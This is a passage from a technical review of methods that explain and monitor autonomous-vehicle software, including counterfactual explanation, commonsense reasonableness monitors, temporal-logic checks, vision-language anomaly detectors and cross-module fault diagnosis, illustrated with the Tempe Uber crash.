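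The other method expresses the controller's behavior as small executable rules, each with its explanation attached. One rule refuses entry if a car is coming through from the other side, and another does so if a priority vehicle has registered. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest that these rules could also serve as the final control code. That would be a large advantage, because the rule that produced a refusal would also supply the reason for it, making the explanation faithful by construction. Rules that exist only in a separate explanation layer can stop matching what the controller does. It is hard to see how the method could extend to perception, where no one writes the rules by hand.

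Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, put the explainer next to the component that makes the decisions. All information in the robot goes to a "central executive". Subsystems may exchange data directly to avoid bottlenecks, but the executive must receive a copy. Inside the executive, a reasoning agent holds beliefs about the world and goals, and chooses among plans that people wrote in advance. The explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from the data, and the plan those beliefs triggered. Neural networks do narrower jobs, such as classifying images.

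Their worked example is a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. An operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, and the explainer answers from its records that the sensors showed an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The explainer then has the agent do a dry run of the instruction, finds that the plan fails because X is too close to a storage drum, and gives that as the reason. This second ability would be useful for cars because an engineer could ask before a drive why the car can't brake hard for an unknown object. In Uber's case, the answer might have exposed the action suppression rule.

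The design suits a rover that picks waypoints better than a car that adjusts its path many times a second. It can also explain how the agent acted on a belief more easily than how the belief arose. In Tempe, such an explainer could have reported that the car kept its speed because it believed the bicycle would stay in the left lane. To say why the car believed this, it would have needed an explanation from the prediction software. Luckcuck and colleagues leave implementation to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how the design performs.

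### Finding causes by simulating other traffic

In the roadworks example, the car has to wait for both an oncoming car and an emergency vehicle, and it would still have to wait if either one were absent. A simple test that removes one vehicle at a time and checks whether the car still waits would therefore reject both as causes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that handles such cases better. The method is based on a psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining many alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors go together with the outcome.

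To answer a question such as "Why did you change lanes?", the CEMA system goes back to a moment before the lane change and uses a probabilistic traffic model to simulate many versions of what could have followed. For each version, it records whether the car changes lanes and how well the car does on measures such as travel time and collisions.

CEMA finds the purpose of the action by subtracting the average outcome without the lane change from the average outcome with it. If the car took 40 seconds to reach its goal with the lane change and 46 without it (invented numbers), saving time becomes a leading reason. CEMA finds causes in the surrounding traffic by fitting a simple statistical model, such as logistic regression, that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did. The features with the greatest weight become the explanation. In the paper's example, the car changed lanes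 to reach its goal sooner, since the vehicle ahead was slower and decelerating.

The moment at which the simulations start affects which causes CEMA can identify. If the oncoming car at the roadworks has already entered the narrow stretch by then, it is there in every simulation. A factor that never varies can't correlate with anything, so CEMA would not rank the car as a cause. If the simulations started earlier, the car's presence could vary between them, and CEMA could then rank it as a cause.

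In simulated driving scenarios, Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA picked causes that agreed with experts' explanations, even with many vehicles present. On average, people rated its explanations at least as highly as those written by other participants, and the explanations increased their trust in autonomous vehicles. Increased trust is weak evidence that an explanation is true, and agreement with experts is better evidence, but the tests gave the car full knowledge of the traffic around it. CEMA looks for causes in the behavior of other road users and in the car's own goals. As published, it could not have identified the fault in Tempe, where the tracker discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

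Related work has moved toward real traffic and more open-ended questions. In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) used counterfactual simulation to look for causal links between drivers in 3,396 scenes from recorded driving. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) describes AXIS, in which a language model sends counterfactual queries to a traffic simulator, such as what would have happened if the car had changed lanes at a given time. The simulation results give its explanations a better basis than free-text reasons that a driving model produces without supporting evidence, though the language model still chooses which queries to send and how to word the answer.

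### Explaining to a machine and to a passenger

CEMA's answers suit a passenger, who can ask a follow-up question if the first answer is too vague. A braking controller must act too quickly for such an exchange, so the first message it receives must give the object's identity, position and time stamp, the uncertainty of each value, and the premises behind the conclusion, all in a fixed format. Beyer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, writing that people benefit from narrative and context, while technical systems process structured, unambiguous information more efficiently.

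MAB-EX first builds the explanation in an intermediate form, then adapts it using a model of the recipient. This order is sensible because other subsystems can still use detail that the car removes for a passenger. Beyer and colleagues also describe a proposal by Fey and others to define an explanation as an update to the recipient's knowledge base. For a machine, this is easier to test than "understanding" because an engineer can inspect the stored knowledge before and after, though the inspection doesn't show that the new knowledge is true.

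The last step, translating the data into ordinary language, can introduce new errors. When Gilpin's simulated car parks successfully, the program gives as a reason that the car's length exceeds the minimum space needed for parking, when it should say that the gap between the parked cars does. A passenger would probably accept the sentence, but software that received the measurements and the inequality could test them directly.

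### What researchers have built

Of the 105 studies that Beyer and colleagues reviewed, only 24 meet their definition of self-explainability, which is a system's ability to generate and output explanations of its behavior while it is operating. Heatmaps, plain logs, and methods that only rank the importance of input features don't count, because the user still has to work out the reason for the behavior.

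The survey places the 24 on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, an explanation exists and somebody can retrieve it. At Level 2, the system recognizes by itself that its behavior needs explaining. Level 3 adds explanations for different recipients, Level 4 lets them adapt or respond to follow-up questions, and Level 5 covers all behavior, including hypothetical cases. Beyer and colleagues found no working system above Level 2. They credit MAB-EX with a Level 4 concept, but its implementation is far below that. Cross-checking in a car depends on tailoring explanations to other subsystems, which this literature has only proposed so far.

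Two of the Level 2 systems concern driving. Ziesche and colleagues trained a neural network to detect anomalies in a model car and assign them to causes from a fixed list. Kridalukmana and colleagues tested explanations from a causal network in a driving simulator. Neither study used a full-size car on a road. The survey may well have missed some work, since it relied on searches of academic databases for terms such as "self-explanation" and "self-diagnosis", and it can't show what companies run in their own vehicles.

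It also found no self-explaining system whose developers had tested the robustness of its explanations, meaning whether they stay stable when the input changes slightly. This is a serious omission for a car. In Tempe, the car's label for Herzberg kept changing, so an explainer that relied on it could have given a different account of the same person each time.

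## Checking whether one subsystem's report is plausible

Gilpin designed her reasonableness monitors for subsystems that engineers can't inspect, either because the subsystems are neural networks or because their workings are another company's trade secret. A monitor therefore compares only the subsystem's output with commonsense knowledge. It labels the output "reasonable" or "unreasonable" and gives the reasons.

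### A street light crosses the road

In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin gives the example of a vision system that reports a street light crossing the street. The monitor in her thesis would process that report in five steps.

1. A parser tags each word as a noun, verb and so on, and picks out the actor ("a street light"), the verb ("crosses") and the object ("the street").
2. The program reduces the verb to a conceptual primitive, one of a few basic physical actions that the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed for representing meaning. They include MOVE, GRASP, INGEST and PROPEL (to apply a force). To choose one, the program searches ConceptNet, a public network of commonsense facts, for the shortest chain of "is a" links from the verb to a word that stands for a primitive. "Cross" becomes MOVE.
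3. It classifies the actor in the same way, as a person, animal, plant, vehicle, object or type of weather. A street light is an object.
4. It applies the rules for the primitive. Only people, animals and vehicles can be the actor in MOVE, so the report breaks a rule.
5. It returns "unreasonable" and the rule that failed, in a sentence such as "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own."

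Context can reverse the monitor's judgment. If the report adds "in a hurricane", the primitive becomes PROPEL because weather can push objects, and the monitor accepts the report.

A second version of the monitor works on symbolic triples and can also check driving plans. It adds commonsense facts to the report, then uses forward chaining, which applies rules to derive new facts and reapplies them to the results. For example, if the light is green and a pedestrian is in the road, the rules imply that the car should yield, so a plan to go is unreasonable. Gilpin's script extracted 221 candidate driving rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual by searching for words such as "if" and "because", and she kept 90.

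### A traffic cone that is too tall

Gilpin also used the monitor on detected objects with measured sizes. She took the nuScenes record of a pedestrian 1.642 metres tall and changed the label to "traffic cone". The monitor compared the height with its information about cones and rejected the label because the object was "too tall".

The verdict was right, but the explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", which is where the pedestrian was. Elsewhere in the thesis, Gilpin takes the safer position that the system should discount an unreasonable output but not ignore it completely, because something may well be there even if the label is wrong.

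The error in the test was also easier to detect than the same error would be on the road, because Gilpin changed the label but left the annotated height correct. The same neural network often produces both an object's label and its dimensions, so a network that labels a person as a cone may also give the person a cone's dimensions. The monitor would then not flag the error.

### How often the monitor was right

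Gilpin wrote 100 scene descriptions, half of them reasonable, and the monitor misclassified 18. It rejected ten reasonable descriptions and accepted eight unreasonable ones. She traced 14 of the errors to ConceptNet and four to the parser. In one case the monitor accepted a description of a hamburger crossing the street, because ConceptNet lists a hamburger as food and food as an animal.

The monitor rejected ten out of 50 reasonable descriptions. That false alarm rate of one in five is far too high for a monitor that runs throughout a drive. The rate might be lower in ordinary traffic, where the same few kinds of object recur, but Gilpin did not test the monitor on real captions from a vision system.

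The driving-plan monitor correctly judged all 24 test cases, which covered every combination of four light states, three actions, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Because Gilpin wrote both the rules and the cases, the result mainly confirms that the program applies its rules correctly.

For the user study, she recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to rate 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half the explanations concerned driving plans and half concerned scene descriptions. In each half, the monitor had judged ten inputs reasonable and ten unreasonable. The average rating was 3.94, and every explanation averaged above 3.5. People rated explanations of "reasonable" verdicts slightly higher than those of "unreasonable" ones, and scene descriptions slightly higher than plans, but neither difference was statistically significant.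 The ratings measure how convincing the explanations were, not whether the verdicts were correct.

### What happens when no rule applies

The version of the monitor in Gilpin's system-wide design labels a report unreasonable unless its rules show that the report is reasonable. This is a closed-world assumption, meaning that whatever the program cannot prove counts as false. One of the perception rules accepts a moving thing if it is an animal. With that rule alone, the monitor would reject a moving car. Engineers would have to add rules for vehicles, loose tires, falling branches and everything else that occasionally moves across a road.

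They will inevitably miss some. For instance, a street light can cross a road on the back of a truck. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a truck carrying traffic lights among its examples of real scenes that could confuse an autonomous vehicle. Gilpin's first monitor makes hard-coded exceptions only for hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods.

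This is a serious flaw in a safety monitor, because reports of rare objects in the road are the ones the car most needs to act on. Separating reports that contradict a rule from reports that no rule covers would help, because the planner could then slow down for an unfamiliar object. Gilpin proposes replacing the binary verdict with a score based on how closely related the words are in meaning, but a rare event would presumably still score badly.

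Her other remedy is to let the car learn new rules. She tested this on the small robot car that treats colored cones as traffic lights. Its monitor logs an error when the colors appear in an unexpected order, such as red directly after green. After the drive, a learning program searches the log for repeated errors. It turns "ERROR red appeared after green" into the triple (red, after, green) and adds a rule that accepts this order.

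The car drove through 15 cone sequences three times each. Five sequences were normal, five contained errors that the program should have treated as exceptions, and five contained repeated errors that it should have turned into rules. The program handled all 15 correctly.

The program's one safeguard against learning bad rules is a sentiment score for the wording of the explanation. Only neutral or positive explanations can become rules. But the scoring tool gives "I saw a yellow light and nothing bad happened" −3 and "nothing good happened" +3, the reverse of what the program needs. "I saw a car run a red light" scores 0, so it passes. The program therefore relies mostly on repetition to decide which rules to learn, but a detector that makes the same mistake every day also produces repeated errors. Gilpin gives the example of a car that repeatedly observes emergency vehicles running red lights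 and must not conclude that it may do the same. She accepts that a person would have to verify new rules.

### Assertions about a model's output

A system can detect some implausible reports without a commonsense database. If a parked car is present in one video frame, missing from the next and back in the third, the detector has almost certainly made a mistake. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) turns such observations into functions that read a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how serious the apparent error is. The "flicker" assertion fires when an object disappears and returns within a set time. "Multibox" fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, and a third assertion compares camera and lidar detections. Each of these assertions took at most 60 lines of code.

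For each assertion, Kang and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen cases in which it had fired. Between 88% and 100% of these cases contained a real model error, with 96% for the flicker assertion. These percentages measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but not how many errors the assertions missed. Some of the errors were in detections with higher confidence than 94% of all the boxes, so a monitor that relied on the detector's own confidence would have missed them.

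The flicker results come from night-time video of a street. The driving data came from nuScenes, which has two labeled frames a second, too few for the flicker assertion. The assertion's precision on a moving car is therefore unknown.

Assertions can also improve the detector. When the detector briefly loses an object, the software can fill in the missing box from neighboring frames and train the detector on the result. In the street video, this raised the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. This makes better use of repeated errors than Gilpin's program, which changes the monitor so that it stops flagging them.

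### One property, five frames

Temporal logic provides a precise notation for such properties, so that one program can check any property an engineer writes in it. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) was designed for perception, and its formulas can refer to each object's identity number, class and confidence. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks formulas in TQTL and a spatial extension of it as the frames arrive. One of their properties, in slightly simplified notation, is:

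∀*i* [ (P(*i*) > 0.8 ∧ M(*i*)) ⇒ ⊖ ∃*j* (*j* = *i* ∧ P(*j*) > 0.7) ]

P is the detector's confidence, M(*i*) means that object *i* is away from the edges of the image, and ⊖ means "in the previous frame". If the detector reports an object away from the edges with confidence above 0.8 in the current frame, it must also have reported that object with confidence above 0.7 in the previous frame. The following example applies this property to a pedestrian in the middle of the image, using invented confidence values.

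| Frame | Confidence now | Confidence in previous frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | No previous frame | Cannot be evaluated |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | Holds |
| 3 | Not detected | 0.88 | Holds |
| 4 | 0.86 | Not detected | Violated |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Holds |

The property holds in frame 3, when the detector loses the pedestrian, because the formula only applies to objects in the current frame. The monitor reports a violation in frame 4, when the detector finds the pedestrian again, and would report none if the detector never did. Engineers can add the reverse property, that every object confidently detected in the previous frame must appear in the current one, but this would also fail whenever someone walked behind a parked van. The original property would fail when the person stepped out again, even though the new detection is correct and urgent.

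A similar formula could require an object's class to stay the same. In Tempe, the label change from "vehicle" to "other" 5.2 seconds before impact would have violated it, provided the tracker kept the same identity number for Herzberg. The value of any such check depends on how often labels change on ordinary drives.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in a driving simulator, with scenarios that included a cyclist on a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly crossed. They measured PerceMon's speed but not how many of its alarms were correct. Checking each frame took 7 microseconds with two objects and 540 microseconds with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a formula refers to at once, so engineers have to keep formulas simple. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces a logic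 with richer spatial relations, which can be computationally expensive to monitor.

### Language models as plausibility checkers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, already contains a great deal of commonsense knowledge that Gilpin had to encode or look up. Brusnicki and colleagues tested whether such models could recognize driving scenes with familiar objects in the wrong context. Asking only whether a scene was anomalous gave mediocre results. Their SAVANT method first has the model describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately, then judge the scene from the image and those descriptions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this raised recall, the share of anomalies found, from 62% to 90%.

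The team also trained a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to give the verdict directly. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested another small model, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, on video clips from practice material for the UK driving theory test. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores.

| Checker | Anomalies found | Normal scenes flagged | Seconds per judgment |
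|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single question (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 77% | 11% | 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with optimized SAVANT (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 90% | 14% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 91% | 3% | 0.08 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B on video (Runwal and colleagues) | 77% | 47% | 0.49 |
| The same model with NF4 compression (Runwal and colleagues) | 11% | 10% | 0.44 |

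The trained Qwen model has by far the best figures, but there are two reasons to discount them somewhat. A Gemini model drafted the labels for its training and test images, which people then reviewed and corrected, so the figures may partly reflect agreement with Gemini. Also, half of the test images were anomalous. If only one road image in a thousand were anomalous, the same error rates would produce about 35 false alarms for every anomaly found.

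It is fast because it answers in two tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Runwal and colleagues likewise replaced open-ended explanations in their video test with a one-word verdict. The fast checkers therefore omit the reasons that made Gilpin's monitor useful to other subsystems. A planner that receives only "Anomaly" can't tell whether to brake for something in the lane or ignore an odd billboard.

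Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 90% recall and 80% precision. On video, their best configuration reached 77% recall and 38% precision, and they conclude that it must not serve as the only safety layer. NF4, which stores each of the model's weights in four bits, worked well on still images, but on video the compressed model missed nine hazards in ten. Overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 69%, because most clips were normal and the compressed model flagged very little, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have chosen the compressed version.

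Larger and newer models are still too slow for urgent checks. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measured how long models took to decide how a simulated car should recover from 20 saved situations. The median was 4.36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 4.69 for Claude Opus 5, including network time. In Tempe, the answer to a query sent when the car first detected Herzberg would have arrived about 1.2 seconds before impact, when even full braking would barely have been enough.

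An unusual scene is not a reliable sign of a faulty report, since a car can handle a truck full of traffic lights correctly and misread an ordinary junction. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has a model predict what the car should do from video that stops before the outcome, then compares the prediction with the car's actual motion. On 235 generated clips, the method caught 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the video in one step, but false alarms rose from 7% to 12%.

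*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) checks object reports for consistency. One model lists the traffic objects in the same image five times, and a second model checks whether the other four lists support the first one. This can expose invented objects that appear in only some of the lists, but it would miss a mistake that the first model makes every time.

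Language models may not be necessary for all of these checks. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) compares numerical representations of parts of an image with a database of scenes in which the system is known to work safely. On simulated anomalies, the best version of this method performed about as well as GPT-4o and also located the anomaly in the image. The method also has the closed-world problem, because a harmless scene that is missing from the database can look anomalous.

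*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the developer choose the highest acceptable rate of missed unsafe paths. The model receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it, and the monitor can answer "safe", "unsafe" or both. The aim is to stay below the chosen rate while raising as few false alarms as possible. Methods of this kind set their thresholds using past examples, so the limit is less reliable when the road ahead differs from those examples.

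## Comparing subsystems with one another to find the faulty one

A monitor with commonsense rules can reject a report of a street light crossing the road, but it can't reject a report that the lane ahead is empty, because lanes often are. If the camera software has missed a pedestrian, the car can detect the error only by comparing the camera's report with another source, such as the lidar's report. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which report to trust.

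*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) uses a method that computer engineers devised in the 1960s for groups of processors that test one another. The car runs many comparisons at once, and the pattern of passes and failures indicates which module is faulty. Like Gilpin's monitors, the method needs only the modules' outputs.

### What the car can compare

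A consistency check tests whether the outputs of two or more modules can all be true at once. The examples in the 2020 paper come from software that estimates the car's position and motion.

Some checks compare a module's output with its input. Visual odometry, which estimates the car's motion from successive camera images, can flag an image that is too dark to use. Similarly, the module that merges all the position estimates can flag any estimate that lies far from the merged position.

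Other checks compare estimates of the same quantity. A car with three inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can detect that one disagrees with the other two. Checks can also compare different quantities if one limits the other. If the GPS receiver places the car at a point that the map shows as water, the receiver, the map, or both are wrong.

The car can also compare current readings with earlier ones. It moves continuously, so two successive positions must be close together. Its brakes have limited power, so a run of extreme deceleration readings can't be right.

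Real sensors never agree exactly, so these comparisons need a tolerance, which involves the usual tradeoff between false alarms and misses.

### Why two modules are not enough

Suppose a car has moved 12 metres in the last second, and three modules estimate that distance, one using lidar data, one camera data and one inertial data. Each pair of estimates must agree to within half a metre. The estimates below are invented.

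| What is really wrong | Lidar | Camera | Inertial | Failed checks | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.1 | 12.0 | 11.9 | None | No fault |
| Camera | 12.1 | 9.0 | 11.9 | Lidar–camera, camera–inertial | Camera |
| Camera and lidar, different errors | 15.2 | 9.0 | 11.9 | All three | Any two of the three |
| Camera and lidar, same error | 9.1 | 9.0 | 11.9 | Lidar–inertial, camera–inertial | Inertial |

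With only a lidar and a camera, the second row would contain a single failed check. That check would show that at least one estimate was wrong, but not which one. The inertial module's estimate agrees with the lidar's and disagrees with the camera's, so the car can identify the camera's estimate as the wrong one.

If two of the three modules fail with different errors, all the checks fail, which shows that two modules are faulty but not which two. If their errors match, the two faulty modules agree with each other, and only the checks against the healthy module fail. When the inertial module is the healthy one, this is the same pattern it would produce if it were broken, so the method wrongly identifies it as faulty.

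The general rule comes from the PMC model, which Preparata, Metze and Chien published in 1967. According to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), earlier methods looked for faults in a computer's individual components, whereas the PMC model has whole units test one another. *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems* (2017) defines a test result as reliable if and only if the tester is healthy. A faulty unit may return arbitrary results, so it may flag a healthy neighbor or pass another faulty unit.

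A system is *k*-diagnosable if the verdicts always suffice to name every faulty module, provided that no more than *k* are faulty. For *n* modules, this holds if and only if three conditions are met:

1. *n* ≥ 2*k* + 1.
2. At least *k* other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number *p* from 0 to *k* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*k* + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

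The first condition requires most modules to be healthy, so two modules can't locate any fault, three can locate one, and five can locate two. The second ensures that a module's testers can't all be faulty, which would leave no reliable test result for it. The third rules out cases where two groups of modules report each other as faulty and no healthy module outside them tests either group.

Having enough modules doesn't help if they run too few checks on one another. Antonante and colleagues give the example of five modules in a ring, each of which tests only the next. Suppose module 5 flags module 1 as faulty, module 2 flags module 3, and the other three tests pass. If at most two modules are faulty, module 1 must be one of them. The other could be module 3, or it could be module 2 if it flagged module 3 wrongly. The tests can't show which, because only module 1 tests module 2, and a faulty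 module's results are unreliable.

The localization system has 11 modules and many more checks, but it is certain to locate a fault only when there is just one. It can fail when the merging module is faulty at the same time as GPS processing or map-based localization, because none of the other eight modules tests GPS processing or map-based localization. Engineers can find this gap from the graph before the car is on the road and add the missing checks.

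Checks across time raise the limit on how many faults the car can locate. Three of the modules update 100 times a second, and by comparing them at a single moment the car can locate one fault. Linking three successive moments produces a nine-node graph in which it can locate three. But each node represents one module at one moment, so a module that stays broken for all three moments counts as three faults. The longer window helps with brief glitches, but it doesn't guarantee that the car can locate a second lasting fault.

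### Three ways to infer the fault

Even healthy perception modules produce errors because their data are noisy. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) therefore allows for checks that give wrong results. Its diagnostic graph has one node for each possible failure, such as an object missing from the camera's list, and one for each check. Lines connect each check to the failures it could reveal. The paper compares three methods of inferring the faults from the check results.

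The deterministic version uses a standard optimization program to find the smallest set of failures that could explain the results. Every failed check must involve at least one active failure, and a module counts as faulty if its output is wrong. In the experiments, this version did not use any of the checks that passed, since two modules can agree and both be wrong. But if only the lidar–camera check fails, the program has to mark one of the two as faulty, even if both agree with the radar.

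The probabilistic version gives each check a probability *d* of catching a failure and a probability *a* of raising a false alarm about a healthy item. The probability that the check passes is the product of 1 − *d* for each failed item it covers and 1 − *a* for each healthy one.

For example, using invented figures, let *d* be 0.9 and *a* be 0.05 throughout, and suppose that the camera is wrong 5% of the time, the lidar 2% and the radar 1%. If the car has only the lidar–camera check and it fails, the most likely explanation is a false alarm (59%), followed by a fault in the camera alone (29%). If the camera–radar check also fails but the lidar–radar check passes, the probability of a fault in the camera alone rises to 81%. The real system learns its parameters from labeled examples and uses an approximate search to find the most probable combination of faults. It represents the calculation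 as a factor graph, a network that links each probability to the failures it depends on.

The learned version replaces these formulas with a graph neural network. Failures and check results become nodes, and connected nodes exchange lists of numbers over several rounds. The network then classifies each failure as active or inactive. It could in principle learn patterns that the probability model can't express, but only if they occur in its training data.

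### The Apollo experiments

Antonante and colleagues tested all three versions in a simulator, using version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their graph covered the lidar, camera and radar detectors and the fusion module that combines their results. Each of the four produces a list of obstacles, and a list can be wrong in three ways: an object is missing or invented, its position is off by more than 2.5 metres, or its class is wrong. Comparing every pair of lists for each kind of error gives 18 checks.

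The checks are simple, and the one for missing objects only compares the number of objects in the area that both sensors cover. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a parked car that isn't there, the counts match and the check passes, although the position check may still catch the error. Half the pairs include the fusion module's list, which Apollo computes from the other three lists, so comparing them provides less independent evidence than comparing two sensors.

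The number of failures the graph can locate with certainty depends on how reliable the checks are assumed to be. The limit is five active failures if a check always fails when anything it covers is wrong, and three if a check might pass when everything it covers is wrong. The experiments with the deterministic version used a weaker assumption, that a check might pass whenever anything it covers is wrong. The limit is then zero, so only measurement supports that version's results.

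The team wrote ten difficult scenarios, including a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck modeled on a Tesla crash in Taiwan, and two turkeys that walk in front of the car. They varied the time of day and added rain and fog. The checks ran every 0.3 seconds, and the simulator supplied the true positions of all objects. The team used 165 of the 1,650 resulting samples as the test set.

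The table compares the three versions with two baselines. The simple baseline treats everything a failed check covers as faulty. The ranked baseline selects whichever module its designers consider less reliable, in the order radar, fusion, lidar, camera. The first two columns count each possible failure separately, and the third gives the share of samples in which the monitor correctly identified whether any module was faulty.

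| Method | Output failures identified correctly | Module failures identified correctly | Presence of a module fault judged correctly | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic (factor graph) | 96.7% | 83.0% | 64.9% | 0.79 |
| Deterministic | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 3.25 |
| Learned (GraphSAGE, best overall) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 64.2% | 0.59 |
| Ranked baseline | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 0.10 |
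| Simple baseline | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.10 |

All the methods in the table were fast enough to run during a drive. The factor graph was best at identifying which outputs were wrong, but the ranked baseline was better at naming the faulty module, and both baselines were much better at judging whether any module was faulty. The factor graph often treats a failed check as a false alarm, as in the invented example above, so it misses some real faults, while the baselines raise many false alarms. Antonante and colleagues themselves consider a baseline sufficient for simple detection.

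An accuracy of 97% also sounds better than it is, because most possible failures are inactive at any given moment. The factor graph's precision was 85% and its recall 67%, so it missed a third of the failures. Adding a second moment in time barely changed its accuracy but raised the best model's precision on outputs from about 90% to 97%.

The 2022 paper also gives a statistical bound on future mistakes. For *F* possible failures and *N* samples, with probability 1 − *δ*, the expected number of mistakes is at most the sample average plus *F*√(ln(2/*δ*)/2*N*). With 16 possible failures and 165 test samples, the factor graph averaged about 1.1 mistakes, and the added term is about 1.7 at 95% confidence. The formula assumes independent samples from the same conditions the car will meet later, an assumption that samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in ten scripted scenarios fit poorly.

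### A deer that two sensors missed

To test whether a warning would come early enough, the team added a scenario that was not in the monitor's training, in which a deer crosses a straight road. The radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so the check between them failed and the factor graph correctly identified the camera as faulty. The alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was traveling at 8.4 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds.

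At that speed, a car travels about 61 metres in 7.19 seconds. A car with the same brakes would need only 33 metres to stop even from 19.9 m/s, the speed of the Uber car in Tempe. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came on average 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. This left time to prevent the accident in the one scenario tested, but the monitor didn't control the brakes, so the experiment doesn't show that the car would have prevented it.

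The alarm also stopped partway through the approach. For a few metres the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it even though it was within theirs. Because their lists agreed, every check passed, and the monitor reported no fault until the radar detected the deer again.

In the Tempe crash, the class check would have failed 5.2 seconds before impact, when the radar-based and lidar-based labels differed. Both labels were wrong, so an explanation that identified only one as faulty would have been incomplete. The planner also relied on a wrong predicted path, and this graph doesn't cover prediction.

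### Later work

Perception modules make so many errors that a car can't treat each one as an emergency. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore ask whether a fault matters for the car's current plan. If the radar detects an obstacle that the camera misses, and the diagnosis favors the radar, their system builds an alternative scene that includes the obstacle. It then predicts how traffic will move in both scenes and calculates

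Pr(*B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ*),

where *A* is the danger to the plan in the scene as the car perceives it, *B* is the danger in the alternative scene, and *θ* is the highest acceptable level. The result is high when the plan looks safe only because of the suspected error. A missed car in a distant lane barely changes it, whereas a missed car in the planned path raises it sharply.

On 100 failure scenarios that the team created in NuPlan, a planning benchmark, this method had twice the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of the next best method. It needs at least one module to have perceived the scene correctly. If every module missed the obstacle, the alternative scene won't contain it.

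Extending the comparison to prediction makes it harder to tell which module is at fault, because a prediction module inherits the errors of perception. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software in simulation, shifts each object's true path by the amount that perception misplaced the object, then compares the prediction with the shifted path. If perception places a cyclist a metre too far left, that metre doesn't count as a prediction error. The method needs the true paths, which a car on the road doesn't have.

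*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses agents based on language models to diagnose failures after a simulated drive. In its motivating example, a real Apollo bug, a car stays behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it has room to overtake. The planner is responding sensibly to a predicted path that would block the maneuver, but the prediction is wrong because of a faulty filter in the prediction module. The agents propose which module is at fault, then check whether its output follows from its inputs and explains what happened downstream. They also have to decide whether an abnormal output is the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error or a reasonable response to one.

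Zheng and colleagues tested this on Apollo 9.0 with nine real bugs from Apollo's history and 63 faults that they inserted into prediction, planning and control. The agents named the right module for eight of the nine real bugs, but for only three when they had no written description of the traffic scene. In most of their errors, they confused neighboring modules. Nine bugs is a small sample. The method is also for engineers who have a recording and the source code, not for use in a moving car.

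There is much less evidence from real roads. Antonante and colleagues left tests on real-world data to future work in 2022, and the later studies also used simulators or constructed failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on camera, lidar and radar faults and finds similar gaps. Many fusion systems cope with a degraded sensor without identifying which one it is. One diagnostic method in the review, by Jin and colleagues, uses the radar only as a fault-free reference for judging the camera and lidar. This makes the fault easy to locate, provided the radar itself has no faults.

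### When modules are wrong together

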